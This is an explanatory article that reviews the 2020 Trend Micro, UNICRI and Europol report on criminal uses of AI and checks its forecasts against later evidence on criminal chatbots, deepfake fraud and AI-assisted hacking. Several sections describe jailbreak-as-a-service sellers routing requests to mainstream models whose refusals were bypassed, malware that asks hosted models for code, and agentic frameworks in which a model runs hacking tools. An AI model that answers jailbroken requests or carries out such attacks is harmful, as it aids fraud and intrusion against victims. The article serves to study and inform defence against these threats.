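# The 2020 report "Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence" by David Sancho and co-authors: its forecasts, its recommendations and how they held up

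## Who wrote the 2020 report and how it made its forecasts

On 19 November 2020, the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report on criminal uses of artificial intelligence (AI). It came out two years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI-written text to the general public. The report surveys how criminals were using AI at the time, describes more than a dozen scenarios for how they might use it next, presents a case study on faked video and audio, and ends with recommendations. The authors say they began by asking, "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?" Six years later, there is enough evidence to compare their forecasts with what criminals went on to do.

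Europol contributed through its European Cybercrime Centre (EC3), which it set up in 2013 to help police in the EU fight online fraud, child sexual exploitation and attacks on infrastructure. UNICRI, the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, dates from 1968 and does research and training on crime prevention and criminal justice. It opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague in 2017 (UNICRI, 2020). Trend Micro makes security software.

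Seven people wrote the text: Vincenzo Ciancaglini, Craig Gibson and David Sancho of Trend Micro; Odhran McCarthy and Maria Eira of UNICRI; and Philipp Amann and Aglika Klayn of EC3. They did not mark who wrote which part, so all seven share responsibility for every claim. Sancho joined Trend Micro in 2002 and is a Senior Threat Researcher, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *David Sancho*. He and Ciancaglini belong to the company's Forward-Looking Threat Research Team, which scouts technology one to three years ahead, according to their later report, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*.

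The authors drew on contributions from the three organisations and on a workshop held in March 2020. The participants came from the International Criminal Court, EC3's advisory groups and the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, a group of cybercrime investigators that Europol hosts. The authors do not record who predicted what at the workshop, whether anyone disagreed, or how the group judged which scenarios were likely. UNICRI attached a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily reflect its views, so the UN's name on the cover does not necessarily mean that it endorses them.

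They wrote for security practitioners, police, policy-makers, researchers and "innovation hubs", and offered the text partly as a "thinking space for ideas". That purpose explains much about the forecasts, because people who want to provoke thought will include scenarios that a careful forecaster would leave out.

### The basic terms

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills to people who lack them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace it to the difficulty of using the cybercrime tools on sale. A second trade grew up in helping buyers configure and run them, and sellers then found that they earned more by selling the tool and the help together as a service. Groups began to specialise, some in breaking into computers and others in renting out networks of hijacked machines, and a customer could commit a fairly complex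 crime with little technical skill. In 2020, Sancho and his co-authors expected AI tools to be sold in this market too.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. The authors knew an early one, GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had released in June 2020. Companies train their LLMs to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer anyway. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. Know Your Customer (KYC) checks are identity checks that banks do before opening an account. Banks often do these checks by video, which makes the checks vulnerable to deepfakes.

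### Uses and abuses, present and future

The authors distinguished between malicious use and malicious abuse of AI. Malicious use meant criminals using AI to further an attack, for instance to automate it or to improve malware. Malicious abuse meant criminals attacking or exploiting someone else's AI system, and the authors gave the example of hacking a smart home assistant.

The distinction is useful because the two problems call for different defences. A bank facing AI-written fraud has to protect its customers and staff, while a company whose AI system is under attack has to protect the system. But the authors did not apply the distinction consistently. They wrote of the "abuse" of deepfakes throughout the case study, although a criminal who fakes a voice to trick an accountant is clearly using AI by their definition. They also presented DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers,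 as a case of subverting existing AI systems. In DeepLocker, the attacker puts a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) inside the malware to hide which computer it is meant for, and does not subvert anyone else's AI. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify, because the criminal first abuses a company's model to get round its refusals and then uses the model against a victim.

Maras (2026), in the UNICRI article *AI crime*, instead sorts offences into crimes against the machine, using the machine, in the machine and by the machine. The first three categories come from David Wall's typology of cybercrime, and the fourth covers crimes that an AI system itself commits. The 2020 report's categories are better suited to forecasts about AI because they are based on the part that AI plays, while hers are based on the offence, which suits a prosecutor.

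The second division was between present cases, which had documented examples or research behind them, and future scenarios, for which the authors wrote that there was "no evidence or literature yet". This division is not quite a clean basis for testing the forecasts. The present section includes academic results, proofs of concept and forum chatter as well as actual crimes, so an item could qualify because a researcher had demonstrated it at a conference. The future section also contains a few things that had apparently already happened. In the passage on KYC checks, for example, the authors mention "anecdotally" that attackers had manipulated live video to show fake identity documents. Crediting the authors with foresight therefore requires checking what they already knew, as well as which section an item appears in.

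### What the authors found in 2020

Most of the AI attacks they could document came from researchers. AVPASS, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2017, disguised more than 5,000 samples of Android malware so well that no antivirus engine on the VirusTotal service detected them. PassGAN, a password-guessing system that learned from leaked passwords, matched 51% to 73% more passwords than a standard cracking tool alone. These results showed what was technically possible, but not whether any criminals had used such methods.

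The authors searched for malware that contained machine learning. They wrote detection rules for three popular machine-learning software packages, TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner. Each rule looked for text in a file that would indicate the package was present. They ran the rules over the files stored at VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files for dozens of antivirus engines to scan, and kept only the matches that several engines had flagged as malicious. The first attempts found a few files, all of them false positives. After refining the rules, the authors found nothing.

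They admitted that nobody can prove such malware does not exist, and the search rules in their appendix give further reasons for caution. They describe searching for both Python source files and compiled Windows programs, but the printed PyTorch rule covers only source files, so it would have missed a compiled program containing PyTorch. Every rule also requires more than two antivirus detections. This keeps out harmless software, but it also excludes any malware that antivirus engines had failed to recognise, and tools like AVPASS were designed to help malware escape recognition. The search could therefore show little more than that known malware did not contain these particular packages in recognisable form.

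In a second search, the authors looked for malware that used AI services hosted by others. They listed the services of the big cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Yandex, and the web addresses that programs use to reach them. They then searched for those addresses in Trend Micro's records of how malware samples had behaved under analysis, and in anonymised reports of connections that malicious software had made on machines running the company's antivirus. Again they found nothing. They suggested two explanations, that cloud services cost too much at scale and that calling them might expose the criminal.

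This search could miss more than the first. It could detect malware that called an AI service from a victim's computer, but not a criminal using AI on his own computer to write an email, choose a target or clone a voice, because that leaves no trace in the malware. Several of the report's future scenarios involve this kind of use. The two searches found nothing, which is decent evidence that ordinary malware had not yet begun to use AI by 2020, but almost no evidence about other criminal uses of AI.

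The authors also read underground forums, where criminals advertise, ask questions and boast. They acknowledged that the number of discussions about AI was "not significant yet". The clearest commercial offer was XEvil 4.0, a program that used neural networks to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to block automated programs. Sellers on Russian forums rented it for 4,000 rubles a week (about US$54 at the time) or 10,000 rubles a month (about US$136). Solving CAPTCHAs automatically lets criminals open fake accounts or post spam in bulk. In a small way, XEvil was already AI sold as a criminal service before the authors made any forecast about such services.

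Other posts advertised a bot that imitated Spotify listeners to inflate a song's play count, and a voice-cloning tool that supposedly needed only five seconds of speech. Gamers asked how to build software that would aim for them. One user of a darknet forum wanted help with DeepExploit, a researchers' tool that automatically tests networks for weaknesses. An advertisement is evidence that someone hoped to sell a product, but not that it worked or that anyone bought it. The authors sometimes overlooked this, as when they wrote that criminals already had AI password-guessing tools "in use" but cited only a forum post listing such software.

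### Forecasts without numbers

The authors gave no probabilities for the forecasts they based on this material. They called some outcomes "likely", others "plausible" or "conceivable", and occasionally found it "safe to assume" something, but did not explain how these terms differed. In the introduction they promised "speculative scenarios that are likely to happen", a phrase that covers most of that range. If a forecaster gives twenty events a 70% chance each, readers can later check whether about fourteen of them happened, but a word like "plausible" doesn't allow such a check.

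The authors also gave few dates. They expected more AI-enabled criminal services in the "near future" and thought all seven deepfake scenarios might occur then too. They wrote that criminals would "soon" have tiny drones that could carry explosives and recognise faces. The closest thing to a deadline is the one-to-three-year horizon of Trend Micro's forecasting team, which would put the near future between 2021 and 2023, but the authors never adopted it in the text. Judging the forecasts by what had happened by December 2026 is therefore generous.

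Loose forecasts can still be tested, but checking whether something similar eventually happened is not enough. Four questions cover most of what needs to be checked.

- **Did the outcome occur?** Criminals have to have done it. Another conference demonstration does not count, since the authors had plenty of those in 2020.
- **Did it occur for the reason given?** The authors argued, for example, that AI takes a large investment in expertise and training data, and that criminals would recover the cost by selling AI services to many customers. If such services appeared for some other reason, the authors got the result right and the mechanism wrong, and their reasoning would be a poor guide to the next case.
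- **Was it already happening in 2020?** A prediction that criminals would rent out AI tools looks less impressive next to XEvil's price list. What the authors could still get right was how far the trade would grow and what it would sell.
- **Could the claim have been proved wrong?** The authors concluded that criminals would "progressively integrate AI techniques" into their attacks. It is hard to picture a 2026 in which that turned out false. The claim about drones is much more exposed, although "soon" leaves it a way out.

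The report does worst on the last question, because so many of its scenarios describe only what criminals could do. Such a statement can help police decide what to watch for, and it may be correct, but whether the crime later happens makes little difference to how much credit the statement deserves.

### Later evidence and the interests behind it

Sancho and Ciancaglini returned to the subject in four later reports, which provide evidence on the 2020 forecasts and contain new ones. *Hype vs. Reality* appeared on 15 August 2023, TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* on 8 May 2024, *Surging Hype* on 30 July 2024 and *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* on 28 January 2026. The two 2024 dates come from TrendAI's *David Sancho*, a list of his publications under the company's newer brand name. Having the same two people watch the same market for so long is convenient, but it also means that two of the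 forecasters have supplied much of the evidence on how their forecasts turned out.

They also work for Trend Micro, which described its products for protecting cloud systems, email and networks in its announcement of the 2020 report (Trend Micro, 2020). Public worry about AI crime is good for that business. Martin Roesler, who headed the company's forward-looking research, said in the announcement that "Cybercriminals have always been early adopters of the latest technology" and that AI was no different, although his colleagues had just searched two large collections of data for AI in malware and found none.

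The complaint applies to the industry as a whole. In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl object to "cyber security marketers" who keep announcing an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime. A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. Trend Micro's researchers reported the searches that found nothing, although this did not help sales, and they printed their VirusTotal rules so that others could run them. The cloud search, however, relied on the company's private data, so outsiders cannot check the result.

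The best available check on the report's forecasts is a study by Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, who have no security products to sell. They studied how criminals were adopting AI, using more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, reaching back over 15 years. They looked at everyday cybercrime and left out organised crime groups and state hackers, so their evidence is most directly relevant to the forecasts about tools and services that criminals sell to one another.

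## Criminal AI services and AI-written attacks

The 2020 report devotes two sentences to the forecast that criminals would sell AI to one another. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought crime-as-a-service would likely include "more and more AI-enabled services" in the near future, because a seller could spread the cost of expertise and training data over many customers. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that AI toolkits on underground markets might give less technically skilled criminals new abilities.

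This is the usual reasoning about products that are expensive to make and cheap to copy. A gang would rarely spend a million dollars on a tool for its own use, but a seller with a thousand customers needs only a thousand dollars from each. The argument's premises are that AI is expensive to build and that criminals have to pay for building it. AI turned out to be even more expensive to build than the authors could have known, but criminals mostly haven't had to pay for building it.

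Sancho and his co-authors wrote in their introduction that AI-as-a-service, meaning AI that companies rent out over the internet, would reduce the skill needed to use AI. But they did not connect this with their argument about costs, in which criminals still had to build the AI themselves.

### What the authors expected of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 was five months old when the report came out. The model could write human-sounding text and turn a description of an application into working code, and Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought it "could truly be, in terms of impact, the next deepfake". That comparison is hard to judge because they also wrote that they knew of surprisingly few malicious deepfakes outside pornography.

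Sancho and his co-authors' other forecasts about text were more specific. They predicted that criminals could produce good phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in less common languages, and could imitate a chief executive's writing style from a few samples to fool staff into making payments. They also predicted that, because a model could write code from a plain description, there might be a new generation of "script kiddies", their term for people with little technical knowledge who attack others with ready-made tools. A weakness of this last forecast is that such people already have tools, so it isn't obvious that writing code was what held them back.

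The authors also expected scammers to automate their emails. A scammer spends much of his time persuading people who will never pay. Software trained on old scam emails could predict the most common replies and handle the first three exchanges, leaving the scammer to deal only with people who seemed easy to deceive. The authors compared this to automating first-level technical support and expected it to cut most of a scammer's costs without reducing his income.

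### From WormGPT to resold accounts

The first well-known criminal chatbot was WormGPT, which Ciancaglini and Sancho date to March 2023. So many sellers have since reused the name that they think a later "WormGPT" is very unlikely to be connected to the original. One operation using the name was seeking investors and claimed to have raised more than US$3 million from 147 of them, a figure both researchers doubt. Another product, DevilGPT, was mostly a collection of other people's AI tools.

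By the end of 2025, fewer new brands of criminal AI service were appearing, and a handful of older sellers remained. Most of them sold jailbreak-as-a-service, which is paid access to a mainstream model whose refusals the seller has bypassed. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no criminal group running a self-built model on its own machines.

Their best example is Xanthorox, whose seller advertised an uncensored model on private infrastructure for US$300 a month. The two researchers found strong evidence that the service was passing customers' requests through concealed channels to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's Gemini, that had apparently been modified.

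Xanthorox was not unusual in this. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and others, which found that 212 jailbreak services ran on only eight underlying services. Hughes and colleagues also found a 2024 forum post in which the apparent developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions. The developers wrote that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak or with the model they used, GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

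Other sellers offered only an account. Forum discussions about reselling OpenAI credit increased a few months after ChatGPT's release, and Hughes and colleagues later found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot platforms. Many users were hitting their usage limits and wanted cheap premium access. In the first half of 2026, a growing number of these offers were scams by sellers who only pretended to have access to Anthropic's model Claude.

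### Scoring the forecast of criminal AI services

The predicted outcome occurred more or less on time. WormGPT arrived just inside the three-year limit of the Trend Micro team's usual forecasting horizon.

The reason given in the 2020 report held up much worse. A thousand customers paying Xanthorox's price would bring in US$3.6 million a year, while Ciancaglini and Sancho put legitimate companies' spending on AI research and development in the billions. The underground market was far too small to fund a competitive model, so sellers resold access to models that others had paid to build. Jailbreaking and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) also take skill, and sellers spread this smaller investment over their customers, which partly supports the 2020 argument. But the report referred to a "substantial initial investment", and a product that needed one would be harder to copy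 than WormGPT was.

The mistake matters because sellers in the market that developed depend on another company's model, and that company can withdraw access. If criminals had built their own models, the market would have been limited by the small number of skilled sellers.

The trade already existed on a small scale in 2020, as XEvil's rental price showed, so the report deserves credit only for predicting its growth.

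The forecast also deserves credit because it could have failed. Criminals might have used ordinary chatbots directly instead of paying a middleman, as many did. Still, "more and more" is an easy forecast to meet when the starting point is a few advertisements. The report was right about the services but mostly wrong about why they would appear.

### How criminals use AI in practice

Criminal AI services have many sellers, but that does not show that their buyers gained anything. The best evidence on the buyers is a study by Hughes and colleagues, first released in March 2026 and later extended. They searched CrimeBB, their collection of forum and chat posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

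Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 that concerned AI. They never counted more than 100 threads a month within these topics. That figure is probably too low, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads on six AI boards where they checked its sorting. The study was more useful for its manual reading, in which two researchers read and coded 3,203 threads and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

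The researchers found much interest in criminal chatbots but very little use of them. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or complained that the tools could not produce working code without expert help. There was no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the chatbots to learn or to make tools. Experienced programmers saved time with AI, but mostly on generic code that required no jailbreak. Beginners still did better with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums, which is the weakness in the 2020 forecast about script kiddies.

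AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on volume. Forum users generated blogs in bulk to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and wrote e-books to sell, often for only a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used models to talk to more victims at once, much as Sancho and his co-authors had predicted, although one forum user observed that a complicated question would expose the machine. The 2020 report had also predicted savings, but it described one innovative scammer cutting his costs. Once thousands of scammers do the same, each earns less per message. According to Hughes and colleagues, scammers complained that automation had made potential victims more suspicious and that some lonely people now preferred to talk to chatbots.

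The forecast about phishing held up better. Hughes and colleagues report that scam messages are notably better written and translated, and they rank the rapid production of convincing emails among AI's larger effects on cybercrime. Much of their evidence comes from defenders' reports, since the forums offered little direct evidence on fraud against companies. They do not break the improvement down by language, so the point about less common languages is plausible but unmeasured.

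The study by Hughes and colleagues contradicts the security industry on how much skill cybercrime now requires. It concluded that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier, whereas Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro wrote in January 2026 that the "barrier to entry has collapsed" and that criminal AI had moved from experimentation to industrialisation. Hughes and colleagues also saw discussion of criminal chatbots decline from early 2024, while Ciancaglini and Sancho described a market that "continues to thrive". Both could be right about the market, since sellers can do well for some time even if their customers are disappointed. Ciancaglini and Sancho looked mainly at what sellers offered, and Hughes and colleagues looked mainly at what users wrote afterwards.

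What forum users wrote is the better evidence about the skill barrier, but the study leaves out professional gangs, and a criminal with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have produced guides and tools for sale, as they usually do on these forums. This is a good reply, because the same forums discussed AI freely where it did help, such as in advertising fraud.

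The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users began adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January. They read 575 threads for this part, 548 of them selected with the help of an AI classifier, and had warned earlier in the study that threads chosen this way over-represent talk about AI coding. But a simple count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the change was probably real. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools.

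### Malware that asks a model for code

In 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, might use AI to choose targets, switch off defences, find new vulnerabilities and spread by itself. They had found no malware calling AI services over the internet, but warned it "might still emerge".

Malware that uses an AI model to generate code while running has since emerged. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe five such families, all of which became known in 2025. Four of them contact a model on someone else's servers.

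| Family | What it requests | Model | What researchers know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Ransomware, or code that gives the attacker remote control | OpenAI | Probably dates from before November 2023 |
| LameHug | Code to find and steal information | A model hosted on the platform Hugging Face | Attackers sent it to Ukrainian state agencies; Ukraine's response team suspects a Russian state-linked group |
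| PromptLock | Ransomware | An OpenAI model that it downloads | Matches a prototype by New York University researchers |
| PromptFlux | New disguises for its own code | Google Gemini | Unfinished and probably still in testing |
| QuietVault | Code to find more data to steal | Gemini or Claude | Steals data from infected machines |

These five examples are weak evidence of a criminal trend. The clearest attack among them looks like espionage, and PromptLock appears to have begun as academic research. Ciancaglini and Sancho also do not describe any of the five as choosing its own targets or spreading by itself, so on this evidence the 2020 forecast about ransomware has not come true.

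The two researchers doubted that many criminals would adopt the technique. Malware that uses a company's model needs an account key, and once the company notices the attack, it can disable every copy by cancelling the key. Malware can avoid this by bringing its own model, as PromptLock does, but then each infection involves a download of about 11 gigabytes, which somebody is likely to notice. The generated code is also unpredictable, so if a hundred infected computers request the same program, they will receive different versions, and some won't work. Criminals have older methods without these problems, so Ciancaglini and Sancho expected AI-generated code to remain a minor feature, useful at most in small, targeted attacks.

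### The outlook for 2026 and the autumn attacks

Ciancaglini and Sancho predicted that "criminal AI won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". They also discussed an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude to carry out multi-stage attacks. They argued that the campaign did not necessarily mean everyday criminals would want such abilities or have the skill to use them.

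This looked sound until September. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was warning that AI would help attackers more than defenders. But on 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered.

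On 24 November the agency announced that the rise had begun. The NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that security companies were tracking such attacks too. The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which an AI model runs hacking tools and selects what to try next. Security testers had developed these frameworks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems.

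The most prominent framework was Artex. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, links it to an October attack on the European Commission and notes an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Ciancaglini and Sancho had relied on a gap between state hackers and ordinary criminals, but that gap narrowed in less than a year.

Their objections to AI malware do not apply to these frameworks, because the attacker uses the model directly and it never has to run inside the malware. An attacker who loses one account can buy another, and a large download on his own computer won't alert anyone. If the model writes code that fails, it can use the error to try again, and the NCSC listed instant learning from failure among the frameworks' advantages. The researchers may well have been right about malware that requests its own code, but attackers'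 use of these frameworks was the larger change. The 2020 malware searches could not have detected it.

Whether criminal AI "exploded" depends partly on what the word means, and Ciancaglini and Sancho never defined it. The NCSC gave no count of attacks. Martin reports that the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that the frameworks were noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

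On the volume of attacks, Kobie (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, that some firms blamed AI for more work than they could take on, although others disagreed. Security firms have an interest in describing high demand, so this adds only a little to the NCSC's account. The NCSC also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in December, but it covers the progress of the most advanced models, which is not evidence of what criminals have done with them. The January outlook was therefore right about the kind of change and held up for about eight months, but it probably underestimated the pace of change in the last three.

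### Do criminals still depend on jailbroken commercial models?

In January, Ciancaglini and Sancho argued that criminals relied on jailbreaking commercial models. Anyone could download uncensored open-weight models, but they judged none as powerful as the modified Gemini behind Xanthorox. Hughes and colleagues found similar complaints about open-weight models on the forums. From late 2024, a jailbreak for a mainstream chatbot usually worked for a week at most, so users turned to models they could run themselves, but found that these were slower and less capable and needed powerful hardware.

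Even then, criminals did not depend entirely on commercial models. KawaiiGPT, a criminal chatbot that Ciancaglini and Sancho list as relying on them, used Gemini but also DeepSeek and Kimi-K2, whose makers release their models for anyone to download. By November 2026 the NCSC was attributing the low cost of the new attacks to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", in the words Martin quotes. (An API is the connection through which a program uses a company's model.) Of these two sources of models, only the resellers fit the January account.

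The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Criminals still rely on models that someone else paid to train, but they no longer have to jailbreak a commercial one. The most encouraging result of the CrimeBB study, by Hughes and colleagues, was that companies' safeguards made AI crime slower and more expensive even when criminals could get round them. That result is also limited, because a company can keep repairing the safeguards on a model it hosts but not on a copy on a criminal's own computer. The NCSC did not give figures for how many of the autumn's attackers were using such a copy.

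## Deepfake fraud and other criminal uses of deepfakes

In September 2019, the AI firm Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. Nearly all of those put a female celebrity's face on a pornographic actor's body. Outside pornography, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol could list only a handful of crimes in their 2020 case study. In the best known, from March 2019, a caller used a cloned voice to pose as a chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to send nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account. The security company Symantec knew of three successful frauds of this kind, including that one.

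Some of the other cases involved no AI. In one, criminals tried to extort €10,000 from a victim with a fake recording of Europol's former executive director, made from a public interview. The authors called such forgeries shallowfakes because anyone can make them with simple editing tools.

A real deepfake took more work. In one common method, a program called an encoder learns to reduce pictures of two people to the features that all faces share, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from those features. To swap the faces, the forger puts a picture of person A through the encoder and then person B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. To make a convincing video, the forger has to do this for every frame. The method also required many pictures of both people, although some online services already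 needed only 250.

### Why so few criminals used deepfakes

The report gave three explanations for the small number of cases. People usually exposed fakes quickly, convincing fakes took skills that criminals would struggle to hire, and older methods of attack were cheaper, quicker and probably more effective. The report forecast that the situation would change as the technology spread, because eventually "criminals will no longer require such high levels of technical skill".

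The 2020 report was right about the skill needed to make deepfakes. Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini, in *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It* (2025), found that criminals could make highly convincing deepfakes with very little money, effort or expertise. Many of the tools are free, and people can use them anonymously. Deepfakes were already easier to make in 2020 than the report suggested. It presented the five-second voice-cloning tool from a criminal forum as an underground product, but its own footnote links to free software on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

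Fakes are soon exposed, but that never explained the lack of fraud well. A faked voice on the telephone only has to fool the victim until they send the money, and nobody else hears it. The explanation still partly applies to disinformation, because a faked video of a politician has to survive public scrutiny.

The explanation that has held up best is that older methods worked better. The report oddly concluded from this that there were easier ways to make money "legally rather than illegally", which it had not argued for. But fraud against companies shows that the comparison between older methods and deepfakes was sound.

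### Faking an executive

Criminals were impersonating executives long before deepfakes. In business email compromise, they pose as a manager or supplier by email and ask an employee to make a payment. A cloned voice or face can convince an employee who would not trust an email.

That is roughly what happened to Arup, a British design and engineering company, in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the finance chief in Britain, according to Dezeen. The criminals then faked the finance chief and several colleagues on a video call. The employee put aside his initial suspicions, Fortune (2024) reported, and transferred HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 payments. Arup lost about a hundred times as much as the energy firm did in 2019. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) described the fraud as one of the first of its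 kind in the city.

Such cases are still a small part of the problem. The best figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, the centre received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of those complaints had a reported link to AI, and they accounted for $30 million, about 1% of the losses.

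The true share is probably higher, but the missing cases may be mostly AI-written emails, which this category also includes. A company that loses money after a fake video call with its finance chief will soon learn that the call was fake, but the victim of a well-written email may never know that a model wrote it. One more fraud the size of Arup's would also have nearly doubled the total.

The 2020 report deserves limited credit for forecasting deepfake fraud, because such fraud already existed, as the report acknowledged. Its corporate examples relied on faked audio, but by 2024 criminals could also fake a group of colleagues on a video call.

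### Faking a relative in trouble

In a distress call, a stranger pretends to be a stranded friend or relative who needs money at once. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought a cloned voice would make this old fraud much more convincing. They also pointed out that ordinary telephone lines have no software that could flag a fake. Criminals can often get the recordings they need from videos people posted themselves.

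The forecast of "grandparent" scams with cloned voices came true. The FBI describes criminals using them and says the scam is spreading to imitations of other relatives and close friends. The 2020 report listed this fraud among its future scenarios and cited no earlier case with a cloned voice, so it is a better prediction than the one about executives.

Recorded losses are small, however. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, and the FBI does not make clear whether every caller used AI. Few frightened victims on a bad line could tell a cloned voice from a good mimic, and some will be too embarrassed to report the scam at all.

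### Passing a bank's identity checks

In a KYC check by video, the customer typically shows an identity document and their face, and the bank compares the two. A criminal who can replace the camera's picture with a generated one can pass as somebody else, or as a person who does not exist. In 2020, Sancho and his co-authors expected criminals to do this "at scale" to open accounts or authorise payments. They had already heard of such attacks, so they were predicting that these would become more common.

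Fraudsters have since adopted deepfake video tools for this purpose, but nobody has a reliable count of the accounts they open. Complaints from the public are a poor guide, because when the customer is invented, there is no identity theft victim to complain. The damage appears when the account receives money from another fraud. Arup's employee paid into five Hong Kong bank accounts, and the criminals had to get control of those accounts somehow.

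Banks also use voice checks, in which software compares a caller's voice with a stored recording of the customer. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cited a claim that these checks had cut account takeovers by as much as 90%, but warned that voice cloning put the checks at risk. They described an arms race between the software that clones voices and the software that checks them.

Criminals have used cloned voices to authorise bank transfers, but they can get into an account more easily by posing as the bank and persuading the customer to let them in. The FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and its warning about the crime describes criminals who pose as the bank's support staff. This again fits the 2020 report's argument about older methods, and it suggests that the voice check was not the weakest point.

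### What the loss figures count

The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI related" in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all the complaints it received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. There is no trend to examine yet because the bureau's annual report for that year was the first to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

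The $893 million covers all complaints "reporting AI-related information", whether or not they involved deepfakes, so it depends heavily on what victims noticed or suspected. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it. The FBI says investment scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of varied conversations at once, and faked videos of celebrities and chief executives to advertise bogus opportunities, but it gives no separate totals for the two uses.

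The FBI also observed that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and took the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had used no AI.

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency. This figure covers every kind of impersonation, with or without AI, so it doesn't show how much voice cloning contributed, although the technology spread over the same period. Losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime grew about fivefold over those years, from $4.2 billion. The two agencies count differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that impersonation grew unusually fast.

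In one survey, 15% of British adults said they had seen deepfake pornography. In another, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. These figures show how many people believe they have encountered deepfakes, but not how much money was lost. Databases of AI incidents show a steep rise in faked content since 2021, but they collect only publicized cases and cannot show how common the crimes are. Predictions by security companies are even weaker evidence. Sancho and colleagues wrote that deepfake tools would only become cheaper and more effective, but the number of crimes may not rise as the tools improve.

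Systematic data on AI-enabled crime therefore remain limited. The evidence can show that a type of fraud exists, and sometimes the minimum it has cost, but not how much AI has added to crime overall.

### The seven scenarios

The case study also described seven ways criminals might use deepfakes in the near future. The authors already knew of examples of several.

| Scenario | What the authors knew in 2020 | Later evidence | Extent |
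|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | An alleged deepfake had destabilised Malaysia's governing coalition | Influence campaigns regularly use AI-made content | Widespread, with limited effect |
| Securities fraud | They cited no case | Faked executives advertise bogus investments, which is a different crime | Little sign of the predicted form |
| Extortion | The faked recording of Europol's former director | 1,764 AI-linked complaints to the FBI in 2025, or 2% of all its extortion complaints | Regular, but a small share |
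| Crimes against children | They cited no case | Growing numbers of reports, including from schools | Widespread, but nobody knows how common |
| False evidence | A doctored recording in a British custody case | Discussion mostly about the risk | Apparently rare |
| Cryptojacking | One website | Only 42 AI-linked malware complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Apparently rare |
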